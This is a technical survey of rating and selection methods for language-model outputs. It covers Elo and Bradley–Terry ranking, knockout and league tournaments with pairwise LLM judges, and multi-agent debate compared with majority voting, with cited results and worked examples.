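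Some rating systems also track uncertainty. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, stores a "rating deviation" with each rating. A newcomer has a large deviation, so its rating moves quickly at first and then settles as results accumulate. A result also counts for less when the opponent's rating is uncertain. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for Glicko that multiplies the gap between the actual and expected result by about 0.67 if the opponent's deviation is 350 points and by 0.99 if it is 50. Glicko-2 is a later version, and TrueSkill is a similar system that uses a different curve for the chance of a win. All three could suit a loop in which new candidates keep joining old ones, since a rating of 1250 after two matches is much weaker evidence than the same rating after forty.

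### Cycles and a single number

A single rating per candidate cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose each pair meets ten times and the judge follows the cycle in nine of those matches. Every candidate then has ten wins and ten losses, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same strength. It predicts a 50% chance of winning for each candidate in every match, although one candidate in each pair wins 90% of the time.

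The schedule can turn such a tie into a false ranking. If A and B meet 30 times while the other pairs still meet ten times each, and the win rates stay the same, A has 28 wins in 40 matches, mostly over B. The fit then puts A first, about 85 points above C, although C beats A nine times out of ten. It puts B last, about 85 points below C, although B beats C just as often.

This problem can also occur without cycles. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to meet, the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average win rates, given enough matches. If some pairs meet more often than others, the order can be wrong even when one candidate does better than another against every opponent, because real win rates may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

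More complex systems can represent cycles by giving each candidate several numbers or by recording a separate win rate for every pair. They need more data and still don't determine which candidate in a cycle to return. With recent judges, cycles are uncommon enough that a single number per candidate is usually a reasonable summary, but the direct results among the top candidates are worth checking before relying on their order.

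### How many comparisons, and between which pairs

For *N* candidates there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 120 for a pool of 16. Even a judge that made no errors would need at least 45 comparisons in the worst case to rank all 16, because each comparison can at best halve the number of remaining possible orders. Errors increase the number of comparisons needed, especially for close pairs. If a judge prefers the better candidate 70% of the time, with independent errors, that candidate's expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 25 comparisons of the pair, but this rises to about 400 if the judge prefers it only 55% of the time.

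Most loops can't run that many comparisons, so the choice of pairs matters. Comparing every candidate with one fixed baseline takes the fewest, 15 if the baseline is in the pool, but the ranking then depends on the baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* ranked 20 models this way, using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout.

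Random pairing keeps a candidate's rating from depending on one opponent. The main requirement is that the comparisons link all the candidates, since two groups that are never compared with each other have no common scale. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which ranked texts by how certain they sounded, used 10 or 25 comparisons per text, depending on the data set. It notes that random comparisons will very probably link the whole pool if the number per text is at least the logarithm of the pool's size. After this first round, the researchers compared texts with close ranks and fitted one model to the results of both rounds.

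That second round follows the general principle that comparisons between candidates of similar strength are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a match is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a 90–10 match, so the even match gives almost three times as much information. The Swiss system, which comes from chess, applies this principle by pairing candidates with similar records in each round, usually avoiding rematches. Four rounds for 16 candidates take 32 comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares attempts at software tasks, using every pair for groups of fewer than five and a Swiss-style schedule for larger groups.

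A related method in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* places a new entry in an existing ranking. It chooses each opponent based on the results so far, so each comparison narrows the range of possible positions. In a table of 16, a new entry needs four opponents instead of 15. The resulting rankings agreed with human preferences almost as well as rankings based on comparing all pairs.

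Active pairing calculates which comparison would be most useful. One measure, from *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, is high when the difference between two strengths is uncertain and falls each time the pair is compared. A system that always chose the pair with the highest value would avoid pairs it had already settled. Singh and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty was better than choosing them at random when selecting among candidate solutions.

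Targeted pairing has drawbacks. Buvanesh and colleagues compared that system with their own, which has the judge score random groups. Random grouping was faster at reducing variance, the part of the error that shrinks as judgements accumulate. On a set of programming problems, however, the tournament-style pairing had less bias, the part that remains. Targeted pairing also makes the schedule uneven, which can distort the order when the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly. Co-Scientist's rules, for example, favour matches between similar hypotheses and prioritise new and top-ranked ones, so some hypotheses will appear in far more matches than others.

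### Tests of Elo on language models

Most tests of Elo in this field rate whole models over many questions. Boubdir and colleagues began with simulations, so that they knew which model was better. They generated 1,000 results between two models with a fixed chance of winning, then replayed them in up to 10,000 random orders. When the better model won 60% of matches or more, the order made little difference. When the chance was close to 50%, a single order often put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging over 100 orders made the ratings stable.

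They then tested with real human votes. Ratings for two models that split their matches 64–36 were consistent across settings, while those for a 51–49 pair changed with K and the order of the matches. They advised averaging ratings over at least 100 match orders and using a small K for closely matched models. But a small K can also make ratings adjust too slowly. In a simulation of three models, K = 1 ranked the second and third in the wrong order even after averaging, while K = 16 ranked them correctly.

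Averaging removes the effect of order but not of chance. A model with a true win rate of 51% against another will still lose most of the matches in about a quarter of 1,000-match samples. When that happens, no rating method can recover the correct ranking from the sample.

Daynauth and colleagues compared several methods on two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena data had 244,978 matches among 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 matches per model. The smaller set, SLAM, had 2,858 matches spread almost evenly among 11 models. For sets of three models in which A usually beat B and B usually beat C, they counted how often the final ranking kept that order. They also fitted each method to three quarters of the matches and predicted the rest, scoring the predictions from 0 to 1.

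| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The researchers advise against Elo because its results varied with K and some ranks remained unstable even after more than 1,000 reorderings. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small or evenly matched data sets and Glicko for large, uneven ones. In their own table, however, Elo made the best predictions on the Arena data.

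Tang and colleagues tested eight data sets, seven from games such as chess and tennis and one from Chatbot Arena, and rejected the Bradley–Terry model as an exact description of each one. Yet on most of them, Elo predicted the next result better than systems that can represent cycles. On the Arena data, Elo's average error was 0.6607, against 0.6611 for a system with several numbers per model and 0.693 for tossing a coin. They explain this with simulations, in which the more complex systems did better when each player had many matches and Elo did better when matches were sparse. Comparisons are sparse in a pool of candidates with only a handful each, which favours a model with one number per candidate, whether a system fits it by Elo or in a batch.

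Later work tends to favour fitting all the matches at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* prefers Bradley–Terry whenever the full match history is available, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) added it to Elo because Elo depends on the order of matches. Order can also affect ratings based on outside checks. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that a model's rating in programming contests, where tests decide whether a solution works, could change drastically with the order of submissions, the choice of contests and chance variation between runs.

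A loop that stores its verdicts can use Elo to choose the next pair while matches are still arriving, and fit a Bradley–Terry model with a prior to the full history whenever it needs a ranking. Refitting a few dozen strengths takes almost no compute compared with the calls to the judge.

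## Selecting one answer by knockout or league

A system that has to return a single answer doesn't need a full ranking. It can eliminate candidates in a knockout tournament until one is left, or run a league and return the candidate with the best average win rate. Chen and colleagues describe both procedures in their 2024 work on provable scaling laws. They prove that, under certain assumptions, enough extra computation brings the chance of a correct answer as close to 100% as the user wants.

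### The two procedures and their costs

A knockout starts with N candidates and runs as follows:

1. The system pairs the candidates at random.
2. The judge compares each pair K times. The candidate with more votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. The winners advance, the system pairs them at random again, and the rounds continue until one candidate remains.

Every match removes one candidate, so a knockout among N candidates takes N − 1 matches. It uses N model calls to generate the candidates and, with K calls per match, K(N − 1) to compare them. Matches in the same round can run at the same time, but each round can start only after the previous one ends, so the total time is that of one generation plus log₂N comparisons.

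In a league, each candidate meets M opponents drawn at random from the pool. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the system returns the candidate with the highest average. Producing N candidates takes N calls and comparing them takes M × N more, but all the comparisons can run in parallel.

With 16 candidates and K and M both set to 4, the knockout needs 76 calls and the league needs 80. If producing a candidate takes a minute and a comparison takes 30 seconds, the knockout finishes in three minutes and the league finishes in one and a half. A full round-robin, which compares every pair once, would need 136 calls.

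The league's averages are comparable only if opponents are chosen at random. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) pairs solutions as soon as they are finished, so raw win rates would partly depend on which opponents each solution met. It therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model instead.

Knockouts were in use before this analysis. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) used one to let a model choose among its own responses without comparing every pair. A knockout can also stop early and return a shortlist. *From What to Why* (2025) cut 5,000 candidate sets of conditions for a chemical reaction to 50, with a panel of agents deciding each match by vote. That took just under 5,000 matches, while comparing every pair would have taken about 12.5 million.

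### How each round changes the odds

A short calculation shows how a knockout improves on a single answer. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate entering a round is correct, and let *q* be the chance that the correct candidate wins a mixed match, meaning one between a correct and an incorrect candidate. The winner of a match is correct in two cases:

- Both candidates are correct, which has probability *p*².
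- One of them is correct and wins, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*.

Adding these gives the chance that a candidate in the next round is correct:

*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (2*q* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*)

Each round raises the share of correct candidates if *q* is above one half and lowers it if *q* is below one half. The change is largest when half the candidates are correct, because mixed matches are most common then.

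Suppose 20% of candidates are correct and the judge's comparison accuracy, *q*, is 0.7. The share of correct candidates rises to 26.4% after the first round, 34.2% after the second and 43.2% after the third. The table continues the calculation and adds a version with five independent comparisons per match, which raises *q* to about 0.84.

| Candidates | Rounds | Correct winner, one comparison per match | Calls | Correct winner, five comparisons per match | Calls |
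|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 43% | 15 | 62% | 43 |
| 16 | 4 | 53% | 31 | 78% | 91 |
| 64 | 6 | 72% | 127 | 96% | 379 |

A pool of eight contains at least one correct candidate 83% of the time, so a knockout with single comparisons fails to select a correct candidate from about half of the pools that contain one. In this example, repeating comparisons is a better use of calls than adding candidates. A knockout among 16 candidates with five comparisons per match selects a correct answer more often than one among 64 with a single comparison per match, and it needs fewer calls. This advantage depends on the judge's errors being independent, but much of a real judge's error is systematic.

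### What the knockout guarantee requires

Chen and colleagues make two assumptions about the problem and the models:

- The generator has some chance, *p*_gen, of producing a correct candidate. It can be small but not zero.
- For every possible mixed pair, the judge prefers the correct candidate with probability at least *p*_comp, which is above one half.

If both hold, the chance that the knockout returns an incorrect answer is at most:

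(1 − *p*_gen)^N + ⌈log₂N⌉ × e^(−2K(*p*_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. In the proof, the second term comes from following one correct candidate through the bracket. In each of its log₂N matches, the probability that the judge's majority is wrong shrinks exponentially as K grows. If the opponent is also correct, it doesn't matter which of them advances.

If 20% of candidates are correct and each comparison has an accuracy of 0.7, this bound falls just below 1% with 32 candidates and 80 comparisons per match, which takes about 2,500 calls. The bound is loose, since the recursion above gives a failure rate below 1% with 64 candidates and 15 comparisons per match, which takes about 1,000 calls.

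A second theorem covers the case where K stays fixed and only the number of candidates, N, grows. The failure rate still falls to zero, but more slowly, as a power of N. At an accuracy of 0.7 with single comparisons, each doubling of the pool eventually multiplies the failure rate by about 0.6. Reaching a 94% success rate would take 1,024 candidates.

The assumption about the judge is demanding because it must hold for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. A judge that is right on 90% of such pairs on average still fails the assumption if it usually prefers one particular incorrect answer to the correct one. The assumptions apply to each problem separately, so a model can meet them on some benchmark questions and not on others.

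Using two different models can help with this. Suppose one model meets both assumptions on problem X, but on problem Y it never finds a correct answer and judges at chance. Suppose a second model has the opposite strengths. If each model does half of the generating and half of the judging, together they meet both assumptions on both problems, although with lower probabilities than the better model for each problem would have alone.

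Statisticians had already studied knockouts with unreliable comparisons. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a 2017 algorithm by Falahatgar and colleagues that finds a nearly best item with a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items. The algorithm assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A's chance of beating C is at least as high as A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. The theorem for language models requires neither this condition nor any assumption about matches between two incorrect candidates.

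### Average win rates and misjudged pairs

The league has a different requirement. Some correct answers, which the generator must have a chance of producing, need a higher average win rate against the generator's typical output than any incorrect answer has. Chen and colleagues call these answers "correct-and-strong". If their lead is at least Δ and the generator produces one with probability *p*_cs, the chance of failure is at most:

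(1 − *p*_cs)^N + 2N × e^(−MΔ²/8) + 2N × e^(−(N − 1)Δ²/8)

The terms cover three ways to fail. The pool may contain no strong correct candidate, each candidate may have too few matches for a reliable average, or the pool may be too small to represent what the generator usually writes.

Because only the average matters, a correct candidate can lose most of its matches against one incorrect answer and still win the league. In the paper's small examples, 20% of the candidates have the correct answer A, 20% have the incorrect answer B, and 60% have the incorrect answer C. When two candidates have the same answer, each wins half the time.

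| | Judge usually wrong on A against B | Judge usually right on every mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 40% | 60% |
| A beats C | 90% | 60% |
| B beats C | 50% | 90% |
| Average win rate of A (correct) | 72% | 58% |
| Average win rate of B | 52% | 72% |
| Average win rate of C | 42% | 40% |

In the left-hand column, the judge prefers the incorrect B to A, but A's wins over the more common C outweigh its losses to B, so a large enough league returns A. A knockout with the same judge would gradually remove C and leave A to face B. If each match is a single comparison, A's chance of winning the knockout peaks at about 63% with 64 candidates and falls in larger pools.

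In the right-hand column, the league fails even though the judge is right more often than not on every mixed pair. B is incorrect, but it beats the other incorrect answers more convincingly than A, the correct answer, does. B could be a polished solution with one hidden error in a pool of obviously bad ones. The knockout works here because A is the favourite in each of its matches.

Which procedure is safer depends on the incorrect answers. A knockout can fail if one of them beats the correct answer directly, and a league can fail if one has an unusually high win rate against all the other answers.

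### Results on GPQA and the comparison with majority vote

Chen and colleagues tested both procedures on GPQA, a set of more than 1,000 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using models that are now outdated. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and an equal mixture of the two, with four comparisons per match. For the mixture, the knockout raised accuracy from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On a harder subset, QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, improved from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates.

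With the same number of candidates, the knockout beat majority vote for every model except Llama 3.1. That comparison favours the knockout, which makes extra calls to compare candidates, so the researchers also compared the methods by number of calls. For the mixture, a knockout among eight candidates, using at most 40 calls, was more accurate than a majority vote over 64. For QwQ-32B, a knockout among four, using at most 12 calls, beat a vote over 16. Counting calls still somewhat understates the computation the knockout needs, because each comparison prompt contains two full solutions. The researchers ran each tournament once per model and data set and gave no error bars.

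The 55% accuracy is well below the guaranteed level of nearly 100%, but many of the questions did not meet the theorem's assumptions. On some, the generator never produced a correct answer, and on others the judge preferred the correct candidate less than half the time. The researchers estimated the judge's accuracy on each question and reran the tournament on those where it was above one half and the candidates were neither all correct nor all incorrect. On these, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. It still levelled off, probably because some estimates were too high, and stricter cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 brought it closer to 100%.

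On a second benchmark, the benefit of more candidates varied by subject. All the models improved on engineering questions, but the results for philosophy were less consistent. The researchers suggest that a judge can compare two chains of reasoning step by step, while judging a factual answer depends on whether the judge has learned the fact. If it hasn't, it may choose correctly only about half the time or less. They did not test this explanation separately.

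More comparisons per match made little difference once the system had used both orders of the candidates and, in the mixture, both models. The judge ran at a low randomness setting, so further calls mostly repeated the same verdict. The term in the theorem that shrinks with K assumes independent verdicts, and these were not independent.

The league performed about as well as the knockout, and the mixture's accuracy rose from 45% to 53% with 16 candidates. Comparing each candidate with four or five opponents gave almost the same accuracy as comparing it with all 15.

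### Comparing candidates one aspect at a time

If giving a judge the same question again adds little, an alternative is to use different questions. In Guan and Du's aspect-wise single-elimination tournament, five language-model verifiers vote on each match. Each has a prompt about one aspect, such as logical soundness, domain knowledge or factual accuracy. Each verifier receives the pair of candidates in both orders and can abstain. The candidate with more votes advances.

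The test of the aspect-wise tournament used eight candidates per problem in five domains: two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, completing a legal chess move, and finding the best chess move. The generators were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, and smaller Gemini and GPT models served as verifiers. The tournament scored highest in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and domain, ahead of majority vote, a scoring model, and a method in which the same verifiers approved or rejected each candidate separately. In the remaining case, Gemini 3.1 Pro on legal chess moves, majority vote got one more problem right out of 300.

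The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, including the generic tournament, which repeats one general question five times per match, so it uses the same number of judgements.

| Task | Majority vote | Separate approval by aspect | Knockout, generic question five times | Knockout, five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.0% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT | 26.9% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
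| Legal chess move | 52.7% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Best chess move, in pawns | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

The generic tournament is the closest to the knockout that Chen and colleagues analysed. It scored below majority vote in six of the ten combinations with GPT-5.2 and Gemini, although some of the gaps were only a problem or two. A plain knockout may therefore waste computation on tasks where answers can match. The aspect-wise version's advantage seems to come from having its verifiers check different things, which makes them less likely to all make the same mistake.

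Some of the gains over separate approval are small enough to be chance. Their 95% intervals excluded zero in seven of the ten combinations tested, but not for either generator on HMMT, which has only 93 problems. With GPT-5.2, HMMT scores ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% across five random brackets, a wider range than the tournament's 3.2-point lead over separate approval. Formats that give candidates a second chance made little difference. On legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, double elimination, in which a candidate is eliminated after two losses, reached 72.3% but required about twice as many matches.

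In matches between a correct and an incorrect candidate, the verifiers' majority chose the correct one 78.4% to 92.3% of the time, depending on the task and generator. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the generator produced no correct candidate. With 16 candidates from GPT-5.2 on HMMT, this happened on 57% of problems, while the tournament failed to select an available correct candidate on only 1.1%. Judging was harder on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct candidate on 28% of questions but the tournament returned a correct one on only 15.3%, so it failed on nearly half of the questions that had one.

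The method also worked when one small model, GPT-5-mini, both generated and judged the answers, raising its accuracy on AIME from 53.3% with majority vote to 64.7%. Users can change the selection criteria by adding a verifier. A conciseness verifier with three times the normal voting weight shortened the selected AIME solutions by 13% to 16%, and accuracy on the two competitions fell by at most three problems in any setting.

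The tournament can use up to about four times as many input tokens as separate approval, because each verifier reads two solutions per match, in both orders. Its rounds also have to run one after another, while approvals can all run at once. Guan and Du also acknowledge that the generators and verifiers mostly came from the same model family, that most tasks had answers a program could check, and that they did not test summaries, long-form writing or code. They expect the method to be most useful on open-ended tasks, but the only evidence for that so far is the search for the best chess move.

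### Judges trained to compare

The tournaments above use general-purpose models as judges. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model specifically to judge pairs. It reasons about two solutions to a mathematics problem and marks each as correct or incorrect.

The training data came from knockouts. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged 2.2 million pairs, and the researchers kept only judgements that were right about both solutions. After they removed judgements in the wrong format, 432,000 examples remained.

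The tournament groups solutions by final answer and compares only solutions with different answers, since a match between two that agree can't change the result. If the judge marks both solutions as correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both as incorrect, both are eliminated.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method averaged 73.0% across three generators and three pool sizes. Majority vote was again the harder baseline to beat, as with the generic tournament, averaging 69.4% against 66.3% for the best model that scored solutions separately. On harder olympiad problems, the method led majority vote by only 33.9% to 32.8% and trailed it in two of the nine settings.

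Liu and colleagues also trained a judge that checks one solution at a time, using the same amount of computation. The pairwise judge assessed correctness accurately 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the single-solution judge. The difference in final answers was much smaller. With 64 candidates on MATH-500, the pairwise judge reached 79.2%. The single-solution judge reached 78.6% when the system discarded the solutions that judge rejected and took a majority vote over the rest. The researchers say the main limitation of their method is slow inference, because the tournament takes several rounds.

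*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained a judge by reinforcement learning, so no one had to write example judgements for it to imitate, though the training pairs still needed labels. The judge reasons at length before choosing one of two responses, and in training it receives +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. In knockouts among 32 candidates, the larger version selected a correct answer on 89.8% of mathematics problems and 61.1% of GPQA questions. GPT-4o, judging the same candidates without special training, scored 56.9% and 46.3%.

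On a benchmark of preference pairs, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on reasoning questions, compared with 90.9% for a judge trained on the same data but without the reasoning. On ordinary chat, the reasoning judge did slightly worse (94.7% against 96.1%).

The same work tested how much accuracy a knockout loses compared with a round-robin, which compares every pair of candidates. With eight candidates per mathematics problem, a knockout takes seven matches and a round-robin takes 28. The larger judge reached 90.0% with the knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings from the round-robin, so the 21 extra matches were hardly worthwhile here if only the winner matters.

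### Learning a comparison rule when the reward is unknown

Chen and colleagues' guarantees assume a good enough judge. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study when such a judge can be learned from data. In their setting, an unknown rule, called the reward, determines whether each response to a prompt is good or bad. The learner sees prompts with several responses each, and the good responses are labeled. It must then pick a good response from a new pool, given that the generator has at least some fixed chance of producing one.

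Their method learns to choose the good response in mixed pairs and ignores pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad. It then compares every pair in the new pool and returns the response with the most wins, which *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists as Copeland's method. Suppose the pool contains B bad responses and at least one good response, and the learned rule is right on every mixed pair. Each good response beats all the bad ones and so has at least B wins, while each bad response can beat only the other bad ones and so has at most B − 1. The response with the most wins is therefore good, however the rule decides between two good or two bad responses.

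Learning the reward first and then returning the response with the highest score can fail where comparison works. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses. One is always good, and the other is good on some prompts and bad on others, with no pattern. No amount of data lets a learner predict whether the second response is good on a new prompt, but choosing a response is still easy. The system returns the reliable response if it is in the pool and the other one if it isn't, since a large enough pool almost certainly contains a good response. A learner that scores responses separately may wrongly mark the unpredictable one as good and return it.

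Hanneke and colleagues prove, in their main theorem, that a learner can succeed with a finite amount of data if and only if the "alignment dimension" of the possible rewards is finite. To define this dimension, take a set of prompts with two responses each. Suppose that, whichever response is chosen as the winner in each pair, one of the possible rewards makes every winner good and every loser bad. Labels for some of the pairs then give no information about the rest. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest such set.

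The theory covers only good-or-bad rewards and needs labels for several responses per prompt, while most preference data records only which of two responses someone preferred. Its guarantee also requires a very accurate comparison rule. If the generator is right 20% of the time and the system may fail on 5% of prompts, the proof uses 19 candidates and allows the rule to misjudge about one random pair in 6,800. That accuracy is sufficient but not necessary, and tournaments can work with far less accurate judges, such as Guan and Du's verifiers, which were right 78% to 92% of the time.

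## How debate among peers works

In peer debate, the models revise their answers, so the group can reach an answer that none of them gave at first, whereas a tournament can only return one of the answers it started with.

### The basic protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used several copies of one model, called agents. The usual form of their procedure is:

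1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. The system copies the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. All the agents revise at the same time.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree, the system takes a vote over their latest answers.

Debate among *N* agents with *T* rounds of revision takes *N*(*T* + 1) model calls, and the prompts are long because each agent reads every other agent's answer.

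In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225 gems and another gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent corrects its ruby count but makes a new mistake with the emeralds and answers 560. It agrees on 595 only after a second exchange.

The wording of step 2 affects the outcome. Agents kept their own answers longer with a prompt that described the other answers as "additional advice" than with a prompt to respond based on the others' opinions. Debates with the "additional advice" wording took more rounds to reach agreement, but the final answers were better.

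### The original results

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with GPT-3.5, three agents and two rounds. The table shows accuracy on five tasks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in self-critique a single agent reviews and revises its own answer.

| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Vote over three answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
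| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 38.8% | not tested | 45.2% |

Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one. In others, the agents agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

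The evidence that debate beats voting is weaker than it looks in the table. The vote used three model calls per question and the debate used at least six. The mathematics test had only 100 questions, with error margins of about four points on each score, so debate's four-point lead could be due to chance. The researchers left out voting on the factual tasks because free-form answers are hard to match, but that reason doesn't apply to MMLU, where answers are single letters.

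The program that reads the final answers can also change the result. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) repeated the mathematics test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With the 2023 method of extracting answers, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the early advantage of debate may therefore have come from the program failing to read correct answers.

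### Variants

Agents that share a model tend to agree too readily, so some systems assign them opposing sides. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had one agent answer, a second disagree with it, and a third manage the debate and extract the final answer. They tested 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, such as how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle three times its radius. The answer is four, not three, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate. In a translation test, some disagreement helped, but telling the agents to disagree on every point did not give the best results.

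Other systems combine different models or roles. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 mathematics problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14, and together they solved 17. Giving copies of one model different personas, such as a doctor and a mathematician, raised its MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%.

Sparse communication reduces the number of input tokens by showing each agent only some of its peers' responses. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, arranged six agents in a ring in which each read only its two neighbours' responses. On a set of algebra problems, the ring scored 66.0%, compared with 64.0% when every agent read all the others, and it used 41.5% fewer input tokens. On grade-school mathematics, both arrangements scored 84.5%. These tests had 100 questions each, so they are better evidence that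 the ring saves tokens than that it improves accuracy.

Later systems decide during the debate which agents communicate with each other. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) bases this choice on the agents' confidence, disagreement and past reliability. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether such designs have a clear advantage over assigning peers at random.

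Summaries are another way to shorten the prompts. Du and colleagues had a model condense the other agents' answers into one text before each revision, and in their test this also improved accuracy.

A stopping rule can also save rounds. In Liang and colleagues' system, the managing agent could end the debate once it judged the problem solved, and debates were limited to three rounds. Most translations needed only one round, and forcing every debate to continue made the translations worse.

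### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues asked how much of debate's benefit comes from the exchange and how much from having several answers. They built a model of debate in which each agent starts with a weight for every possible answer. The larger an answer's share of the total weight, the more likely the agent is to give it. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for each time it appears among the answers the agent can see, including its own. In this model, the agents' reasons for their answers have no effect.

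In symbols, agent *i* has weights α = (α₁, …, α_K) for *K* possible answers, and answer 1 is correct. The agent produces its answer *y* in two random steps:

θ ~ Dirichlet(α), then *y* ~ Categorical(θ)

The first step draws a probability for each possible answer, written together as θ, and represents the agent's uncertainty about the question. The second step draws an answer according to θ and represents the randomness of text generation. Together they form a Dirichlet-compound-multinomial model. Averaged over both steps, the chance of answer *k* is its weight α_k divided by the sum of all the weights. If **c** lists how many times each answer appeared among the visible agents, the new weights are α + **c**.

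Let *S* be an agent's total weight and *p* its belief in the correct answer, meaning that answer's share of the weight. If all *N* agents are identical and read everyone's answers, an average of *Np* of them will answer correctly. The expected belief after the exchange is then:

(*pS* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it can see. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate can move the belief up or down, but the average change is zero.

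#### A worked example

Suppose three identical agents choose between two answers, and each puts a weight of 6 on the correct one and 4 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After one exchange, each agent's total weight rises from 10 to 13.

| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
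| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives exactly 60%, the same as before the exchange.

A vote over the three original answers is right in the cases covered by the first two rows, or 64.8% of the time. If the agents exchange answers once, answer again and then vote, the vote is right 64.6% of the time. All of the improvement over a single agent comes from voting on the original answers.

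The theorem is about each agent's expected belief, so the accuracy of the vote can still change slightly. If the correct answer started with 40% of the weight instead, the same exchange would raise the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.4%. Changes this small would not justify doubling the number of calls.

Sparse communication does not produce an upward drift in the average belief here either. In a ring of four agents, the expected belief of some agents may rise while that of others falls. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the beliefs after one exchange are 40%, 40%, 20% and 40%. The expected values after the next exchange are 40%, 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%, so the average stays at 35%.

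### The test on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues then ran real debates among five agents on benchmarks covering arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and predicting which of two responses people preferred. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
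| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote had the highest average for both models and used five calls per question, while two rounds of full debate require 15. For Qwen, however, the lead came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points without arithmetic.

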